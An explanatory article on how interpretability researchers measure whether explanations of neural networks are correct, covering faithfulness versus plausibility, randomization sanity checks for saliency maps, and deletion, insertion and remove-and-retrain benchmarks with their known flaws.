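# How interpretability researchers have tried to measure whether their field is making progress

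## What interpretability research is and why its progress is hard to measure

Interpretability research is the study of how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's beginnings to the late 1960s and its modern form to around 2014, just after deep learning first worked well in practice. Researchers produce explanations of which parts of an input or a network matter for some output, and of what those parts do. The field has many kinds of explanation and no agreed way of telling which ones are right. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have therefore worked on how to measure whether an explanation is correct, whether one method of explaining is better than another, and whether the field as a whole is making progress.

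### What researchers try to explain

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are its parameters. A training procedure, rather than the developers, sets the parameters by adjusting them a little at a time, over a great many examples, until the outputs are good enough. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns this way "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

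The parameters stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with the input. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network computes on the way to the output. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation for each position in the input. In a language model, a position is roughly a word.

Suppose a language model receives the words "The capital of France is" and continues with "Paris". Researchers have several ways of explaining why.

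A saliency map is a picture or list showing how much each part of the input mattered to the output. Here it might give "France" a high score, "capital" a lower one and "the" almost nothing. Many methods compute the scores from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed very slightly.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property they choose. If a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, can detect whether a sentence is about France or Italy, then those activations contain information about the country, but the model may not use it.

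A circuit is a small subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to look for a circuit. Researchers run the model on "the capital of Italy is", copy some of the resulting activations into its run on "the capital of France is", and see whether "Rome" replaces "Paris". This finds components that matter for the difference between the two sentences, but misses those that handle what the sentences share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Ablation is the general term for removing or replacing part of a model to see what changes.

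Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model in terms of its neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Researchers hope that a latent corresponds to one feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents internally. For example, one latent might be active whenever a text mentions France. Adding that latent's direction to the activations to push the model's answers towards France is an example of steering.

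A saliency map concerns the input, a probe concerns what information is available, and a circuit concerns how the model gets from the input to that information. Because these explanations are about different things, it is not obvious what it would mean for one to be better than another.

### Why there is no answer key

Most machine learning researchers measure progress against ground truth, the known correct answer. A photograph of a cat comes with the label "cat", and a model's score is the share of labels it gets right. Nobody has a label for why the model answered "cat". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to score methods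 against.

The argument holds for ordinary trained models, but not for networks that people built by setting the parameters by hand or compiling a short program. People know how those networks work, and Sharkey and colleagues count them among the ways of testing an explanation. But they are small and tidy, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a large trained model.

There may also be no single correct explanation of a network's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. One is underspecification, where many different explanations fit the same observations equally well. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour on their own. If two separate sets of components can each retrieve "Paris", two research groups could find different circuits that pass the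 same tests, and disagree about the explanation. Narrowing the class of admissible explanations helps with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions on the network. In either case, the paper argues, researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives.

### How a convincing explanation can be false

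The best-known example of a misleading interpretation involves neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ranked the sentences in several datasets by how strongly they activated the neuron, then examined the top ones. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and reported historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have wrongly concluded that the neuron responds specifically to questions about the meaning of songs.

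Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators, who did not know whether they were reading top-ranked or randomly drawn sentences, both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons. They also both found one for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. The top-ranked sentences therefore did share patterns, but these were poor evidence that a neuron represented anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to geometry. Each dataset covers a narrow range of English, and BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

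Sometimes it is impossible, even in principle, to tell from the training data what a neuron means. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article "el", and a neuron that determines this choice. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could mean "doctor" or "male". The difference matters because only the "doctor" reading would show that the model infers gender from profession. Telling the two apart requires sentences unlike those in the training data.

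Researchers can even obtain explanations where there is no learned mechanism to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because they did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for a BERT model with random parameters. A probe on its activations still predicted, with some success, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depend on the input words, and a probe can use that.

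Pictures make progress even harder to measure. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give the example of a heat map that highlights a cat's ears. It creates a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not the network relied on the ears. Some saliency maps turned out to look much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. Leavitt and Morcos argued that reliance on intuition had in some cases produced "illusory progress". They wanted researchers to keep using intuition but turn it into hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

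### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to distinguish two qualities that are mixed together in the examples above: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. A program that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions will probably sound sensible, but nothing in its training makes its output reflect how the model reached those decisions. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and a judge relies on the explanation, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome.

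Whether explanations help people work better with a model is worth measuring for its own sake, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful to how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated this with an invented case in which a heat-map over a text highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the map looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the map bears no relation to how the model reached its answer.

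They also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They expected that papers refuting methods by counterexample would keep succeeding without showing which methods are good enough to use. They wanted researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Grading faithfulness by degree requires researchers to decide what to measure.

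### Early calls for rigour

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noted that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. After reading the literature, Lipton concluded that the word was ill-defined, which made these claims "quasi-scientific". Some authors meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works. Others meant post-hoc explanation, which is any useful information extracted from a trained model, such as saliency maps. Transparency itself could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation, that every part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training algorithm has provable properties.

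People often said that linear models, which simply add up weighted inputs, are more interpretable than deep networks. But a linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs may be harder to follow than a compact network, so whether the claim is true depends on what "interpretable" means. Lipton asked anyone offering post-hoc explanations to name a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it. He warned that methods tuned to satisfy people's subjective demands could produce "misleading but plausible explanations".

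Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, took up the question of evidence. Evaluation at the time, they wrote, leaned on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of test:

- **Real users and real tasks.** Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the researcher checks whether they diagnose better, ideally against doctors who have explanations written by other people. This is slow and expensive, but it tests the system on the job it is for.
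- **People on simplified tasks.** Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict the model's output for a given input, which the authors call forward simulation. Such tests are cheaper, and suit general questions such as what kind of explanation people can follow under time pressure.
- **No people.** The researcher computes a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, such as how few inputs a model uses.

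Tests without people are by far the most convenient, but Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that someone should first show, with human subjects, that the proxy is reasonable. To find good proxies, they imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. Researchers could use it to work out what makes an explanation useful for different tasks. They admitted that the table would be expensive to fill in, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

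This scheme is in some tension with Jacovi and Goldberg's later advice. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to present something in terms a human understands, so testing it should involve people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality undermines any test of faithfulness. Forward simulation partly satisfies both views, because participants predict what the model will do instead of rating the explanation, and their predictions are checked against the model's output.

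### Four questions to ask of a measure

Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on five dimensions, including stability, completeness and causal validity. Measures can also be faulty, so similar demands apply to them.

Researchers can test a measure of explanation quality on networks where the right answer is known. The correct explanation of a hand-built or compiled network should score well. A network with random parameters has no learned mechanism to explain, so if an account of how it detects sentiment scores highly, the score reflects something else.

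*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined how repeatable automated explanation scores and related metrics are. Explanation scores rate how well a language model, given a written description of a neuron or latent, predicts when it is active. For a metric of how coherent the activating examples are, the random draw of examples accounted for 67% of the variance in one model and 62% in another. Under the most stable score, researchers who used different language models to write the descriptions would get similar averages but still disagree substantially about which features were the most interpretable.

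A measure of progress should separate good methods from bad. One candidate is whether readers find a pattern in the top sentences. In the BERT results, neurons score 80% on this measure, random directions 82%, and randomly drawn sentences 14%. So the measure detects something, but it can't show whether neurons are better units of explanation than arbitrary mixtures of them.

*Does it compare the method with a simple baseline?* A baseline is a simple method that a new one must beat to show that it adds something. A tool that uses SAE latents to detect texts about France adds little if a search for the word "France" works as well. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent faults. Sharkey and colleagues add that showing only that a method is useful, and not whether it is competitive, may favour methods that work only on easy, best-case tasks.

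A good answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a good answer to the others. For example, counting the words in an explanation gives the same result every time but doesn't measure whether the explanation is true.

### Judging an explanation and judging a field

A measure of progress can judge a single finding, a method, or the whole field. Testing whether one proposed circuit really produces "Paris" is different from testing whether the method that found it usually finds correct circuits, which requires many cases and preferably a shared benchmark. Judging whether the whole field has advanced is harder still, and researchers can't do it by adding up published successes because, as Barez and colleagues point out, papers often report carefully selected examples and may leave out failures.

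The scores also don't share a scale. Researchers assess SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering by how much it shifts behaviour, even though all three can be used to steer a model. Barez and colleagues write that this mixture makes it "hard to compare them and measure progress".

What counts as progress also depends on the goal. Sharkey and colleagues list several ways methods can improve: how well they divide a network into parts, how deeply they describe those parts, how much of the network and how wide a range of tasks they cover, and whether they follow mechanisms as these form during training. Monitoring a model for one kind of bad behaviour may need only a shallow description of a few components. Showing that a model has no mechanism for deliberately behaving badly would require a nearly complete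 account of the model. A year's work could therefore bring the field much closer to the first goal but hardly any closer to the second.

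## Testing saliency maps on networks with random weights

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a photograph looks like, but researchers can still show that some maps are wrong. If a method produces the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, that map cannot explain anything the trained network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea. One randomizes a trained network's weights, and the other trains a network on data with randomized labels.

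Until then, researchers had mostly judged new saliency methods by eye. The inventors of SmoothGrad, one of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested, openly relied on visual comparison because they had no ground truth (Chaszczewicz, 2023, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*).

### The methods

The networks in these experiments were image classifiers, which compute a score for each class of object. The saliency methods all start from the gradient of the score for a chosen class, but process it differently.

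- **Gradient.** The map shows each pixel's gradient as it is.
- **Gradient times input.** This multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- **Integrated Gradients.** This averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank reference image, usually black, to the real one. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the real image and the blank one.
- **Guided Backpropagation.** Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the output to the input. Guided Backpropagation does the same, but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes a ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero if its input is negative.
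- **GradCAM.** This uses the network's last convolutional layer, whose activations form several coarse grids laid over the image. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by the Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail.

SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the same image.

### The two tests

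For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues took a trained network and replaced the weights of its top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. They recomputed the saliency map, then repeated the process on the next layer down, continuing until every layer was random. They randomized their largest network, Inception v3, which was trained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection, in 17 steps. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact, to find out which layers each map depended on. They followed the same procedure with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

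For the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images and trained new networks until these got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right. Such a network can only memorize the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They gave the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stays the same after the shuffle does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

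For both tests, Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar two maps are in several ways. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. They computed it with the signed scores and again with absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, using the average, spread and covariance of the values in each patch. The last measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of the edges in each map.

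### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when the weights or labels were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. In the weight test, their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as relevant, so an observer could have taken them for sensible explanations.

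The maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the shape of a bird after several rounds of randomization. They were also similar to the original maps when measured by SSIM, HOG or the rank correlation of absolute values. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The methods that passed and those that failed were less clearly separated than these verdicts suggest. Measured by SSIM, GradCAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two failing methods did. Adebayo and colleagues based their judgments on pictures and several curves together, not on a single cut-off score.

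"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants most resembled that output.

Adebayo and colleagues used a very simple network to show how outlines can appear in a saliency map without any training. The network slides a single 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the gradient changes there too and the edge shows up in the map. The researchers suggested that something similar might happen in deeper networks.

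### Why the outline of a digit survives

For gradient times input there is a simpler reason. Take a row of eight pixels that crosses a white digit on a black background, with black as 0 and white as 1, and invent gradients for a trained and a random network:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
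| Gradient, random | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gradient × input, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, random | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The two gradients are only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.10 between their absolute values. Multiplying each gradient by the input sets every background pixel to zero, whatever the weights, and leaves nonzero values on the digit. Both maps therefore show the digit, and the rank correlation between their absolute values is 0.97. With signs included, it is only 0.03, because the weights still determine which parts of the digit count for or against the class. Integrated Gradients with a black reference image behaves the same way, since it also multiplies by zero wherever the image is black.

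### Replies about signs and inputs

The first objection came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients. In *A Note about*, they responded to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. They attributed the maps' apparent insensitivity to random weights to the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and counted pixels that score zero only because they match the reference image. The later paper reported the correlation with and without signs, and the signed results support their objection. But the objection doesn't apply when people view the map as a plain heat map, which doesn't show signs.

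In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication by the input from Integrated Gradients to test whether it kept the input's outline visible after the weights were randomized. Without it, the maps for Inception looked random from the third step of randomization onwards, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original map was about half that of the standard version. On a BERT model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, both versions were sensitive to the weights. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and researchers add up the scores across that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, which leaves no visible outline of the input. A method's failure on photographs therefore doesn't imply that it will fail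 on text.

### The task can decide the result

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the test has a more basic problem, because even a good method could give similar maps for trained and random networks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network also responds mostly to the digit. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since they often have a single object in the centre. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the test.

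They therefore designed tasks in which the correct saliency map for a trained network should differ from the map for a network with random weights. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digit images, then trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify the change. A third task used pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. On all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with several objects, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that mattered.

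These demonstrations rest largely on example pictures, but they show that Guided Backpropagation's maps depend on at least part of the model, though not necessarily all of it. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) analysed eight methods that replace the gradient with modified backward rules, including Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They found that only DeepLIFT's explanations depended on the parameters of later layers. This is compatible with the demonstrations because training on a new task also changes the early layers, so a map that doesn't depend on the later ones can still change.

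Yona and Greenfeld concluded instead that the check may be too weak to distinguish between the two methods, since both pass once researchers choose the tasks carefully.

### Why noise does well

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two measures. Guided Backpropagation and LRP do worse than the gradient on tests that randomize the network's weights. But they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on a test that blurs the regions each map marks as important and measures how far the class score drops. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their explanation of the conflict doesn't depend on LRP being good.

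Gradient maps do well on this test partly because it uses SSIM to compare maps. The SSIM formula includes the covariance between matching patches of the two maps. If one map is random noise, the expected covariance is zero and SSIM is close to its minimum, so a map that contains no information gets an almost perfect score for having changed. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are statistically similar to noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the model.

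The other part lies in the order of randomization, which starts at the top layers and leaves the lower ones trained. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, nothing built on top of them can respond to it, with trained weights or random ones. A faithful map should leave the patch blank both times. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a theorem for a single neuron with random weights: if one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of equally many activations, the chance that the smaller ones contribute more is at most about 3%. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, the class scores before and after were still correlated. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, and a method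 could do better on the test only by becoming less faithful.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters. They would use the weight test only to check whether randomization changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also concede that blurring creates unnatural images, so the rival measure isn't ground truth either.

### Repairing the test

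Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions. The smooth version averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before measuring similarity, so that random detail cancels out. It also randomizes from the bottom layer up. The efficient version drops the comparison of two maps altogether. It sorts the scores in a map into bins and computes their entropy, which is high when the scores spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase in entropy once the whole network is random:

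(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A map of pure noise gains nothing here, because it is as disordered before as after.

With smoothing, the gradient-based methods scored worse, while Guided Backpropagation's score barely changed. The largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best on every task. In some settings, a map of random scores ranked slightly above GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP. Without ground truth, it is hard to tell whether those methods or the measure is at fault.

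Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the original test and its revisions. A reliable test's result should barely change after a tiny disturbance to the input or the model, and should change a lot after a large one. They combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1. On MNIST the efficient version scored between 0.62 and 0.74, against 0.54 to 0.60 for the original. On ImageNet the scores were much closer, and the original was ahead in three of eight comparisons. The revisions are an improvement, but they don't make the ranking of methods trustworthy. The maps from every method they tested changed to some degree under randomization, so all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, pass if the test is treated as yes-or-no.

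### What a pass means

A map that passes the weight test depends on the network's parameters, but not necessarily in the right way. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and output the resulting noise would pass. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes sensitivity to parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

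Failing the test is also weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. It shows that, for the network, images and way of displaying the map that were tested, the output would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. That is reason enough not to debug that network with that map. But as Chaszczewicz points out, it doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights in general. Adebayo and colleagues hoped that their work would be a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

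### How the check spread

Researchers soon began to design methods with the tests in mind. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input and LRP to compare the gradients for all the classes, not just the chosen one, and to set pixels judged irrelevant to zero. The modified methods passed the tests, but the paper said only that the maps might also have improved, and it called for checks that disrupt the network less.

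After that, the weight test became a routine step in papers on new methods. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports a pass for its method, which learns which pixels to mask. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) includes the test in an appendix, where every method compared passes. *SUNY* (2023) has a "Sanity Check" section that illustrates its pass with a single photograph, while *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports correlations over 1,000 ImageNet images. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie ran the layer-by-layer version on a new type of image classifier. Hedström and colleagues added their revisions to Quantus, a public software library for evaluating explanations. The tests are also taught, for example in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by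 Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, which presents passing them as a necessary condition.

The label test takes more computation because it requires training another network. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) includes it, with the same 95% threshold as in 2018. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey that lists both tests as standard checks, calls the label test extremely time-consuming because a network takes a long time to memorize random labels and needs specially chosen training settings.

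Researchers have continued to study the methods that failed in 2018. Hedström and colleagues included Guided Backpropagation among the ten methods in their benchmark, and *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a new theory of why it and LRP behave as they do. These papers don't show how many people still rely on the maps in practice. Chaszczewicz observes that people continue to consider explanation methods for high-risk decisions in healthcare despite many results on their limits.

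In 2020, the masking paper used the name "sanity checks" for both the original weight test and a test that removes the highlighted pixels and retrains the classifier. Researchers have since compared trained and random networks to test other kinds of explanation, including written descriptions of neurons and SAE latents.

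## Removing the parts an explanation calls important

A saliency map can pass the randomization tests and still mark the wrong pixels. To check whether it marks the right ones, researchers remove the parts of an input that the map ranks highest and measure how much the model's output degrades. If those parts mattered, removing them should degrade the output more than removing others. This method is ablation applied to the input rather than the model's components.

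### Pixel-flipping

One of the earliest versions, pixel-flipping, appeared in 2015 together with the saliency method LRP. It worked on black-and-white images, where removing a pixel simply means switching its colour. Later that year, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs:

1. Divide the photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by saliency.
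2. Replace the top square with random colours and record the network's score for the class it originally predicted.
3. Continue down the ranking without restoring the earlier squares, until 100 of them, about 16% of the photograph, are gone.
4. Subtract each recorded score from the original one and average the differences.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If f(x₀) is the original score and f(xₖ) the score after k of L removals, then for one image

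AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to L.

A higher average over all the images means a better method. On three collections of 5,040 photographs each, LRP scored higher than the plain gradient and an older method called deconvolution. On one of the collections, the gradient did worse than a random ranking of the squares. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP, but they pointed out that the test doesn't rely on the rule LRP uses to distribute its scores.

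### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two similar scores that became the most widely used. Researchers had often graded saliency maps by whether they fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. That method penalizes a correct map if the network relies partly on something outside the box, such as the road beneath a car.

To compute the deletion score, researchers black out an image's pixels, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, until none are left. The score is the area under the curve of the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so a lower score is better. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred copy and restore the pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better.

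Suppose two maps of the same photograph give these probabilities:

| Fraction removed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The area under the curve between two neighbouring points is their horizontal distance, 0.2, times their average height. For map A, the five average heights are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025. They add up to 1.2, which gives a deletion score of 0.24. Map B scores 0.50, so map A is better, since lower scores are better. The AOPC of the same curves, 0.63 for A and 0.41 for B, also favours A.

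Petsiuk and colleagues introduced these scores with a saliency method that is also called RISE. It hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives a pixel a high value if the class probability tends to stay high when that pixel is visible. On a standard ImageNet network, RISE did better on both scores than GradCAM and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Its deletion score was 0.108, against 0.123 for GradCAM and 0.122 for LIME, and its insertion score was 0.727, against 0.677 and 0.694. This lead is not very surprising, because RISE makes its maps by hiding pixels and tracking the class probability, which is close to what the scores measure.

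Petsiuk and colleagues knew that whatever replaced the missing pixels could mislead the network. An oval patch of photograph on a plain background, for example, might look like a balloon. They used a blurred background for insertion because it reduced this problem. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what was in a small blurred region.

### Inputs the model never saw

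Blacking out half the pixels in a photograph makes it unlike anything in the training data, so the class probability may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, which means most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

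In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", researchers compute a saliency map for every training and test image and replace the 10% of pixels it ranks as most important with the average colour. They train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy, then repeat the process for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. A better saliency method should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

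Hooker and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until the 12 useless inputs were gone.

They then applied ROAR to ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), training five networks for each method and removal level. For comparison, they also tested a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every removal level. Averaging with SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared,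 which squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

The plain gradient had passed the randomization tests, so an explanation can depend on a network's weights and still do badly on ROAR. But it is odd that methods with access to the network do worse than chance, and later work gives reasons to doubt the benchmark.

### Problems with retraining

One weakness, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, is that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. Suppose a network recognizes a bird by its beak and a map correctly marks the beak. Once the beak is removed, a new network can learn to use the wings instead. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the map scores poorly even though it was correct. Hooker and colleagues argued that removing different fractions of the pixels would reveal such redundancy, because accuracy drops sharply once the last useful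 feature disappears. This drop can show that the image contained several useful features, but not which of them the original network used.

A second problem is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked region leaves a hole on the correct side. The retrained network can classify the image from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map fails the test.

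Rong and colleagues described the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known, which is what researchers want to measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the class by itself. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image, and it can cancel the second. But if the filler is a constant colour, the mask is visible in the altered image and adds nothing new, so the third term is zero and none of the second is cancelled.

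Researchers trained a network on masks alone, without any of the photographs' colours, to test how much a mask reveals about an image's class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that saw the full images. A random mask reveals nothing about the class, so what the other masks reveal may partly explain why real methods did worse than random masking on ROAR.

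The smoothness of an explanation's map also affects its ROAR score. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a new method did slightly worse on ROAR than GradCAM, whose maps are smooth. Smoothing the new method's maps closed the gap, although the network had not changed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry maps.

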